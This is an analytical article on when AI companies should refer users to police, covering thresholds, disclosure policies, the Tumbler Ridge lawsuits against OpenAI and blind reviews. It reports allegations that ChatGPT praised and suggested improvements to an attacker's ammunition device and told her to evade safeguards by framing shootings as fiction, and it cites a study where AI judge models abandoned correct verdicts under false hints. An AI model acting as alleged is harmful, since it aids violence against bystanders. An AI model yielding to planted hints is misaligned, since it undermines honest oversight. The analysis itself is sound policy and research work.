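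Suppose the police in one country can properly investigate 100 referrals a year, and the 100th strongest case has a 5% chance of serious violence. The practical threshold is then 5%, even if the formula gives 1%, because weaker cases would take time from stronger ones.

Swets and colleagues found the same difficulty in inspections of aircraft wings. Cracks are so rare that even moderate or strict cut-offs tend to produce an unworkable number of false alarms. This makes a low threshold impractical, even though a missed crack could kill many passengers and a false alarm only takes an aircraft out of service.

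A limit on the number of cases can also mean that the same conversation is referred in a quiet week but not in a busy one. The company should record every case it would have referred if there had been time. If there are many, it needs more investigators, or an agreement with the police on how many cases they can handle.

### Objections to the formula

Many people will object to weighing a death against a stranger's liberty. In a decision about a biopsy, the same patient risks both an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer, so the patient's preferences can set the ratio between the two harms. A referral burdens one person for someone else's benefit, and a harmless user has not agreed to that.

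This is a serious difference, but a company sets a ratio even if it doesn't state one. If it refers users who have a 2% chance of violence, it accepts referring 49 harmless people for each dangerous one. Publishing the ratio at least lets people argue about it.

The objection does support adding limits that the formula cannot override. Swets and colleagues mention the different goal of fixing the highest tolerable false-positive rate and detecting as many true cases as possible within it. A company with a billion users could promise to refer no more than one harmless user in a million each year. That would cap mistaken referrals at about 1,000 a year, however much good the formula predicted from a higher limit.

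Another objection is that nobody knows whether a user's chance of violence is 0.5% or 5%, but the decision often doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the plausible range is 2% to 20% and the threshold is 1%, the decision is the same throughout the range. If the range includes the threshold, the average is the best guide. For example, a user who is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 3% chance has an average chance of 1.55%, which is above 1%. In such a case, it is also worth reading more of the conversation before deciding.

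Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should take the option with the best expected result even if its advantage is not statistically significant, just as a commuter should take the bus that has been faster on average. That is reasonable when the estimates are honest, but a reviewer who already wants to refer somebody can easily guess 2% instead of 0.5%. Reviewers should therefore write down the facts behind the estimate and compare them with earlier cases.

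The unequal distribution of harm is harder to deal with. C is an average, but a police visit is much more dangerous for some people than for others. If a visit did ten times as much harm in a country with violent police, the formula would raise the threshold there from 1% to about 9%. Potential victims in that country would then receive less protection, through no fault of their own. Finding a safer recipient for the report, such as a mental health crisis team, would be better than raising the threshold.

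False alarms also affect some groups more than others, such as the closely policed group in Pollanen's invented example. Treating a score as the same probability for everyone would be unfair to that group. Where it has enough cases, a company should therefore measure precision separately for groups such as teenagers, people who write fiction and users in different countries.

### Putting the criteria in writing

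If reviewers have no agreed threshold, each will use a different one. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians checked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with electrical currents. According to Swets and colleagues, the technicians' false-positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Some technicians were more skilled than others, but many of the differences came from how much evidence each required before reporting a crack.

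A reviewer cannot tell from a chat that the chance of violence is 1%, so the written criteria have to list observable facts that indicate the probability. These might include repeated statements about the same real person, efforts to get a weapon, or scouting a place, as well as signs of lower risk, such as evidence that the user is writing fiction. The criteria should also name the predicted act and the period, because a threshold set for serious violence within a year can't be applied to a mass attack this week.

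No list of criteria will cover every case. Psychologists illustrate this with a formula that gives an 84% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tomorrow, when the psychologist knows he has just broken his leg. Swets and colleagues note that a direct threat to a named victim could be a similar case, because such threats are too rare to be included in the standard violence formulas. Reviewers should be able to depart from the criteria, but they should record why, so that others can later check whether the departures led to better judgments than the criteria would have.

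Each version also needs a date so that people who later review a decision can find the criteria that applied at the time. OpenAI's policy on government requests, for example, has a version number and an effective date of 1 January 2026.

### What six companies tell their users

In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) searched 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI for written conditions on disclosure. They collected the documents in October 2026 and compared them with eight criteria for a justified referral, based partly on American rules about when doctors, therapists and email providers may break confidentiality. They left one criterion out of the comparison because it concerns what the state does with a conversation after receiving it.

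| Condition or procedure | Companies that state it |
|---|---|
| Referral only for imminent risks to life or physical safety | OpenAI, if its safety notice overrides its privacy policy |
| A person reviews the case before a referral | OpenAI |
| Only limited information goes to the police | Microsoft, if its narrower provision applies |
| The police or government named as recipients | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta |
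| The person or place at risk must be identifiable | None |
| The specific facts that decide a referral | None |
| The user learns of the referral afterwards | None |
| Which document applies when two differ | None |

The last row makes even the better answers uncertain. OpenAI's April 2026 safety notice described referring people who pose an imminent and credible risk to others. Its September 2026 privacy policy kept a much broader right to share data with governments, including to protect OpenAI's own rights or property. Reading only one of these documents will mislead a user about what OpenAI may do.

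Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share data to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". Anthropic also reserves the right in its terms of service to report users to the police "at our sole discretion". This wording would permit almost any threshold. None of the documents contains different criteria for different countries, although a police visit does much more harm in some countries than in others.

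Five of the companies have a policy of telling users about government requests for their data, usually with exceptions for emergencies. Google says it will tell the user once it learns that an emergency has passed. Cheon and colleagues recommend telling users about referrals too, with delays where this would increase the danger or obstruct an investigation.

The study examined what companies disclose, so it cannot show how they make decisions in practice. Three of its authors judged the documents separately, and all agreed on 41 of 48 points. Their disagreements mostly concerned vague wording about the seriousness of the harm, the information shared and advance notice.

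Cheon and colleagues recommend that companies normally refer a user only when the risk is imminent and the target identifiable. They would allow an exception when the chat shows concrete preparations and a reviewer has confirmed an intent to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. Users could easily understand this rule, but it could miss many attackers, since few of the 63 shooters the FBI studied had leaked an intent to harm a specific target. Counting a named target and a date as evidence that raises the estimated probability of an attack would probably be better than requiring them.

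A company should also publish how often it expects to be wrong, which the study's criteria don't require. Cheon and colleagues ask only for the deciding facts and the exceptions, not the detection algorithm. If a company still worries that publishing detailed criteria would help attackers avoid detection, it could give the exact criteria to an outside auditor.

### Checking the criteria against cases

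Before using new criteria, a company should write down how many flags, reviews and referrals it expects in a year, and how many of the people referred it expects would otherwise have become violent. It can then compare the forecast with what happens. OpenAI already publishes similar counts for government requests. Its report for July to December 2025 gives the number of requests of each type, how many led to a disclosure and how many accounts were affected. OpenAI could add a table for its own referrals.

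Random audits can find mistakes that nobody complains about. Suppose a company's reviewers dismiss a million flags a year, and a second group rereads 1,000 of them, chosen at random, without knowing the first decision. If 20 should have gone to an investigator, the company has probably dismissed about 20,000 such cases.

Auditing conversations that the machine never flagged is harder. The invented machine misses 100 attackers among about 999 million unflagged users, so a random sample of a million would probably contain none. Auditors should instead look for conversations that meet the written criteria. Even this needs a large sample, because if they check 10,000 unflagged users and find nothing, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 people among a billion users.

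It is more efficient to take extra cases from just below the machine's cut-off and adjust for the uneven sampling afterwards. Audits also expose more private conversations to strangers, so auditors should not see names and should read only what they need.

A company can also test criteria on past cases while hiding the outcomes. Suppose it combines 480 flagged chats from people who did not attack anyone with the chats of 20 people who later did. The criteria select 15 of the attackers and 24 of the others, so their precision appears to be 38%. But this figure is too high because the test set contains a much larger share of attackers than the company would see in practice. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains the same problem in medical studies that oversample patients with a disease.

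Among the invented machine's real flags, there are about 1,100 harmless people for each attacker, so the criteria's precision would be about 1.3%, just above the 1% threshold. But with only 20 attackers in the test, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Reviewers might also recognise a famous attacker's messages from the news, so less publicised cases would give a fairer test.

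Whoever decides which past cases were truly dangerous should not know how the company rated them. Swets and colleagues warn that a test will appear more accurate than it is if its own results help determine the right answers. For example, the police might classify a man as dangerous partly because OpenAI had reported him.

Finally, the company needs a rule for changing the criteria. It could review them every six months, and sooner if it starts serving a new population or learns something important about the effects of police visits. It should also investigate every attack by a user whose case the reviewers closed. If the company expected two such attacks a year, one or two would be no surprise. The chance of six or more would be only about 1.7%, so seeing that many would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low.

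The rule also has to allow the criteria to become stricter. A missed attacker makes the news, while a harmless person visited by police may never tell a reporter. If a company changes its criteria only after public failures, it will keep loosening them.

### How many more people did OpenAI's looser criteria catch?

O'Leary's letter does not say how many more referrals OpenAI expected from its looser criteria, which no longer require a user to mention a target, means or timing. Rijo points out that the company gave its count for the third quarter of 2026 without a baseline.

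An older count would help, but it would not isolate the effect of the criteria. The number of users and the quality of detection may have changed between 2025 and 2026, and reviewers may have become more cautious after the attack. To isolate that effect, OpenAI would have to apply the old and new criteria to the same cases.

Suppose reviewers investigated 10,000 cases in a year and closed them without a referral under the old criteria. OpenAI could draw 500 at random, hide what happened later and ask reviewers to apply the new criteria. If 15 of the 500 qualified, the looser criteria would add about 300 referrals a year, with a plausible range of about 180 to 490.

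At a threshold of 1%, one future attacker justifies about 100 referrals, so those 300 referrals would be justified if at least about three of the people would otherwise have committed serious violence. If only one would have, and that person was someone like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whether the referrals were justified would depend on how much more weight a mass killing deserves. A threshold of 0.1% may be more suitable for an attack with many victims, and it would justify about 1,000 referrals for each attacker.

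OpenAI says it would refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account today, but it is easy to write criteria that would have caught one known attacker. A rule to refer everyone who mentions guns would have done it. OpenAI could apply its old and new criteria to a sample of closed cases and count the extra referrals. It could do this without waiting to see who became violent, and publish the result in the Community Safety Report it has promised for early 2027.

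## Judging a past decision fairly

Courts were judging people for failing to prevent violence long before chatbots existed. In a negligence case, the court considers whether the defendant acted reasonably given what they knew at the time or would have known if they had taken proper care. A mistaken judgment is not negligent in itself, but a defendant who failed to read a relevant file can't use ignorance of its contents as a defense.

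Plaintiffs must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that the carelessness caused the harm. A company that made a careless decision can therefore still win if it had no duty to act or if acting would not have helped.

### *Tarasoff* and the Hand formula

The leading American case on warnings began in Berkeley in 1969. According to Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, a patient named Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tarasoff, when she came back from Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him to hospital. Officers took Poddar into custody, decided that he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The director of psychiatry then ordered staff not to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months after he confided in the psychologist.

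In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that therapists who conclude that a patient is seriously dangerous, or who should have concluded this by the standards of their profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

The American Psychiatric Association had objected that therapists who predict violence are wrong more often than they are right. The judges answered that therapists need only the skill and care that is ordinary in their profession, so "proof, aided by hindsight" that a therapist judged wrongly does not establish negligence. They added that a warning does much less harm than locking a patient up, and they considered some unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that other warnings might save. This second answer is the threshold argument without numbers, since a milder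 intervention requires less certainty. But the judges did not say how many unnecessary warnings would be too many, which matters more for ChatGPT, with around a billion users, than for a therapist with dozens of patients.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, the court did not have to decide what counts as a careless prediction, because Poddar's therapists had predicted violence. Justice Mosk, in a separate opinion, wanted to remove professional standards for predicting violence from the rule because he thought such predictions were too unreliable. Under his version, a therapist could be liable for doing nothing about violence they foresaw, but not for failing to foresee it. That distinction matters for Tumbler Ridge, where the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own staff foresaw the danger.

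Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Under his formula, a defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The jurors in the drawbridge experiment had to apply this rule. It amounts to the threshold formula if the burden includes the harm to innocent people whom the company would refer.

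The formula is easy to misapply. The invented 1% threshold for a police referral was based on the assumption that a referral prevents one attack in ten. A court that counted the whole loss from an attack, instead of a tenth of it, would put the threshold at 0.1%. Jurors can also get the probability wrong. They need to estimate the chance of an attack among everyone who looked the same to the reviewers, but they hear about only one of those people.

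### Proposals for a duty to warn or report

*AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) proposes a narrow version of the *Tarasoff* duty for AI companies. It would apply only after software had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case, and it could start with the most serious and credible threats. Lior, a law professor, thinks such a duty might be less controversial for AI companies than for therapists, who have strict confidentiality obligations.

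She also recognizes that moderators are not clinicians, that many violent conversations name no victim, and that a company might monitor less to avoid learning anything that could make it liable. Her proposal does not fully solve that last problem, because a company could avoid the duty by having people review fewer flags. The duty could also encourage too many referrals, because the family of someone the company failed to report may sue for millions, while a harmless person who gets a police visit will seldom sue.

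In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort proposes that legislators require companies to report serious threats instead. American and Canadian law allow a company to disclose a user's messages in an emergency but do not require it to. Her model is the American law on child abuse images, which requires platforms to report what they find, though not to search for it, and fines the largest platforms up to $850,000 for failing to report. Companies would send a tipline the content that their algorithms flag as a serious threat, and experts there would decide what to pass on to the police. She points out that the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to tell the authorities about suspected threats to life.

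If companies sent every automated flag, the tipline would have the same trouble as the police who receive abuse-image reports, but with material that is much harder to check. It would make more sense to send only the cases that a company's reviewers consider serious. A tipline could also collect cases from several companies, ask the police what happened to the people concerned, and measure how often each kind of threat leads to violence. This would be a big advantage, though Van Dort does not mention it. She concedes that a reporting law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it was unclear whether the threat was imminent.

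BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that soon after the ban became public, Canada's government threatened to legislate, while experts urged caution. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued for openness about companies' practices instead of compulsory police reports. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people checking such safety systems are those who profit from them. These positions are largely compatible. A government could first require companies to disclose their criteria, referrals and errors to an independent body, then use that information to decide whether compulsory reports would do more good than harm.

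### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The first seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school during the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints. British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable and disgraceful, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued on 21 September, asking the court to make OpenAI pay for the recovery, including a new school, and change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)).

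The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded in June 2025 that the user posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. One complaint alleges that Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs team, or someone under him overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part. The statement Bond quotes does not address whether the investigators recommended telling the police.

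OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to British Columbia, arguing that they concern the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account was in California, and that some families could recover little more than funeral costs under the province's law.

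On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had relied on *Tarasoff*, saying that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for the attacker. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It has made a similar argument about the Florida State University shooting, where it also says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

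Both sides can cite *Tarasoff*. The therapists' duty came from their relationship with the patient, and the judges left open whether foreseeable harm could create a duty without such a relationship. Stacey can argue that a company has that kind of relationship with someone if it talks with them for months, reads the conversations and can cut them off. But the court found that the campus police owed Tarasoff no duty, even though they had held Poddar in custody and knew why the psychologist was worried. OpenAI can argue that it knew its user less well than those officers knew Poddar.

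On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed, except for passages about making weapons and explosives, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She does not seem to have ruled on dismissal or on moving the cases by early December. A ruling that dismisses the suits because OpenAI had no duty to warn, or one that lets them continue, will not show whether the company's decision was reasonable.

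The lawsuits also concern what ChatGPT wrote to the attacker, which Corley called a central issue. CP24 recounts magazine reports that the chatbot called an ammunition device she had made "super cute", suggested improvements, and told her she could get around its safeguards by describing shootings as fiction. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of the chats. If the reports are accurate, the rarity of attackers is a poor defence of those replies. A chatbot should decline to improve an ammunition device even if the chance of an attack is tiny, because a harmless user loses very little when it declines.

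### A review that hides the ending

Since warnings about hindsight do not work, a fair review has to keep the outcome from the people doing the judging. OpenAI or an outside investigator could do this as follows:

1. Fix the date of the decision. For Tumbler Ridge, this is the day in June 2025 when OpenAI decided against a referral.
2. Rebuild the file as it stood on that day, with the messages, the account details and the criteria then in force. Leave out the second account, the news reports and anything the police found later.
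3. Draw other files at random from accounts that reached the same stage of review in the same months and whose owners are not known to have hurt anyone.
4. Give the mixed files to several experienced reviewers who do not know the outcomes or how many attackers there are, and have each decide whether to refer each user.
5. Count how many of the other users they would refer.

The comparison files need to be drawn at random because someone picking them by hand could choose mild ones and make the attacker stand out. Some reviewers may recognise the Tumbler Ridge conversations, now that a court has released them. An investigator could recruit reviewers outside Canada, ask them afterwards whether any file looked familiar, and discard the answers of those who say yes.

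It would be worth running the review twice, with one group seeing only the messages that OpenAI's reviewers opened in June and another seeing everything in the account at that time. If only the second group would refer the attacker, the main mistake was reading too little. This corresponds to the legal distinction between what a defendant knew and what it should have known.

The reviewers will probably disagree. If 19 out of 20 would refer the attacker, OpenAI's decision is hard to defend. If only 11 would, the decision was within the range of reasonable opinion that *Tarasoff* allows therapists. Agreement among reviewers isn't conclusive, however, because a whole industry can be careless. Judge Hand held in 1932 that tugboat owners could be at fault for having no working radios, even though few tugs carried them.

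Most discussions of such cases leave out the count in the last step. Suppose that 10,000 accounts reached human review in one quarter, and the test uses the attacker's file and 199 others. The reviewers refer the attacker and three of the others. Three referrals in 199 implies about 150 across all 10,000 accounts, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 430. One mass attacker among 150 people is about 0.7%, well above the 0.1% threshold that might suit an attack with many victims. If the reviewers had referred 60 of the others, the total would be about 3,000, and the share would fall to 0.03%.

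Even the 0.7% is too high, because the investigator chose that quarter because it contained an attacker. If such an attacker appears only once in eight quarters, the same standard would lead to about 1,200 referrals per attacker, a rate of 0.08%, which is just below the threshold. A company therefore has to count similar cases over all the years it has records for, including the years when nothing happened.

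### Criteria, compliance and consequences

A blind review shows what careful people would have done with the file, but not whether OpenAI had sensible criteria, whether its staff followed them, or whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI's June 2025 criteria required an imminent and credible risk, and the attack was eight months away. If "imminent" means days or weeks, even a reviewer who knew when the attack would happen would have had to conclude that the risk did not meet the criteria. OpenAI had a legal reason for this wording. As Van Dort explains, the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law, generally forbids communications companies to give the government their customers' messages, but makes an exception for emergencies that require disclosure "without delay". In her ruling on secrecy, however, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that this law applies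 to ChatGPT.

Whatever the legal position, the criteria were poorly suited to detecting planned attacks. The FBI's study of 63 shooters had been public since 2018, so a company that looked for a target, a method and a date could have known in 2025 that it would miss many attackers. It would have had to check its own cases to know how many more harmless people a looser rule would flag.

OpenAI's later conduct is weak evidence that it was wrong not to alert the police in June. Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not done so, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the account today, but both knew about the attack by then. American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to precautions the defendant took after an injury, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to take them.

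But OpenAI may have changed its criteria before the attack, since O'Leary dated the work on them to several months before her letter. Global News asked when the new criteria took effect, and OpenAI did not say. If they were in force by late 2025, there is a second decision to judge, which is whether to apply them to accounts the company had recently banned. The case for doing so would not depend on hindsight, just as a hospital that adopts a better way of reading X-rays has good reason to recheck its recent patients.

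The two accounts of whether staff followed the criteria could both be true. OpenAI says it found no "credible and imminent planning". According to McIntyre, the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the authorities. These accounts are compatible if the two employees thought an attack was credible but their managers did not think it was imminent. In that case, the decision would have followed the criteria, and any fault would lie with the people who wrote them.

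A referral also might not have changed anything. The police already had their own warnings about the attacker. A report that she was writing about attacks on real places, as one complaint alleges, would have been new and more specific, and officers would have had eight months to act on it. They could have interviewed her, spoken to her mother and school, or looked again at her access to guns. But the campus police in Berkeley heard from a psychologist who believed his patient would kill, and they let the patient go.

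This uncertainty matters more in court than in a review of the company's practice. Civil plaintiffs usually have to show that a precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose a referral prevents one attack in ten. If a company fails to refer 100 future attackers, ten attacks happen that referrals would have prevented, but no victim's family could show that theirs was probably one of the ten. A referral can therefore be clearly worth making even if failing to make it probably did not cause the attack.

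### The alarm that staff raised beforehand

The best argument against OpenAI is that about a dozen of its employees were worried enough in June 2025 to discuss calling the police. They did not know the user would kill anyone, so hindsight could not have caused their concern. They had also read the messages, and judging such messages was their job. If the plaintiffs are right that trained investigators recommended a referral, managers needed a good reason to refuse.

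OpenAI's best reply is that nobody outside the company knows how many other users caused equal concern. Employees were alarmed before the attack, but the public heard about this case because of the attack. If managers refused 100 referrals that staff proposed in 2025, and one of those users became a mass killer, the risk among the refused cases was about 1%, ten times the 0.1% threshold that might be appropriate for such attacks. If they refused 5,000, the risk was 0.02%, and they may have been right to refuse.

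The first number seems closer to the truth than the second. A company is unlikely to have a dozen people debate each of 5,000 users in a year, so the case was probably unusual even at the time. This is only an inference from press reports, and the debate might have been large because staff disagreed or the user was in another country. The reply is also weaker from OpenAI than from a neutral observer, because OpenAI has the records and could publish a count without naming anyone. Cheon and colleagues cite Christakis, who notes in a 2026 paper that companies across the industry largely don't disclose the number of such referrals or their error rates.

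OpenAI's records may already contain much of the answer. In March 2026 Canada's AI minister asked the company to reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the police. According to the minister, Altman said the reassessments were already under way (Osman, 2026). No result seems to have become public.

| Record | Who has it | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
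| Reviewers' notes and messages from June 2025 | OpenAI | What they read, how worried they were and what they recommended |
| Every case in which staff proposed a referral and managers refused | OpenAI | How many other users caused equal concern |
| The criteria of June 2025 and the date of each change | OpenAI | Whether the decision followed them, and when the account first qualified |
| Results of the reassessment that the minister requested | OpenAI | How many more people the new criteria would refer |
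| Earlier contacts with the attacker, and the handling of similar tips | Canadian police | Whether a referral would have changed anything |

The lawsuits could reveal some of these records, because plaintiffs can demand documents if the cases go ahead. The other users have a much stronger claim to privacy than the attacker, since they are presumably alive and most have done nothing wrong. A court-appointed expert could read their files and report only the counts.

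Until then, the public evidence supports stronger criticism of OpenAI's criteria than of the people who applied them. If investigators did recommend a referral, and such recommendations were as rare as the size of the debate suggests, OpenAI should probably have made the referral. Learning that there were thousands of such recommendations would be a good reason to withdraw that judgement.

### AI models as reviewers

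A blind review of thousands of files would take people months and expose many private conversations to strangers. AI models could read the same files in hours. A model trained only on text from before February 2026 and without web access would also not know about the attack, which nearly all Canadians have heard of.

However, a hint in the file can sway a model too. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, asked four models to judge whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving a database. The models could run code and inspect the results. Each judged the same work three times without a hint and three times with a note that a "domain expert" had reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. Even a remark by someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one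 in ten.

Checking the evidence did not protect the models from false notes. When one of the two Claude models switched to a wrong verdict, 67% to 75% of the time it had investigated and stated the correct conclusion before deferring to the note. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes that falsely reported failure did more damage than notes that falsely reported success. That is worrying for a review after an attack, when nearly every hint suggests that somebody failed.

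These tasks had right answers that a program could verify. Whether a user is dangerous is much less clear. Brown and colleagues suspect that models are easier to sway when answers are harder to check, though they did not measure this directly. The effect on judgements of violent chats could therefore be larger, but nobody seems to have tested it.

Anyone who uses a model for a blind review should remove the ban notice, the classifier's label and the staff's comments from each file. They should also word the request neutrally, as in "Would you refer this user under these criteria?", because "Should OpenAI have reported this user?" suggests that something went wrong. Brown and colleagues found that asking a model to check for a fault swayed it far less than telling it that the fault was there. Their simple remedies reduced the harmful changes of verdict but did not eliminate them, and also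 made the models ignore some correct hints.

An investigator can measure the remaining bias by adding a false note, such as "police later arrested this user", to a random selection of files and counting how many verdicts change. People should also judge a few hundred of the same files, because models often mistake role-play for real danger.

Companies have the same problem when they use a model to review flagged conversations. The model is normally told that another system flagged them, which hints that the user is dangerous. If its verdicts change when the flag is removed, it is partly repeating the first system's verdict, and the company should not count the two as independent checks.
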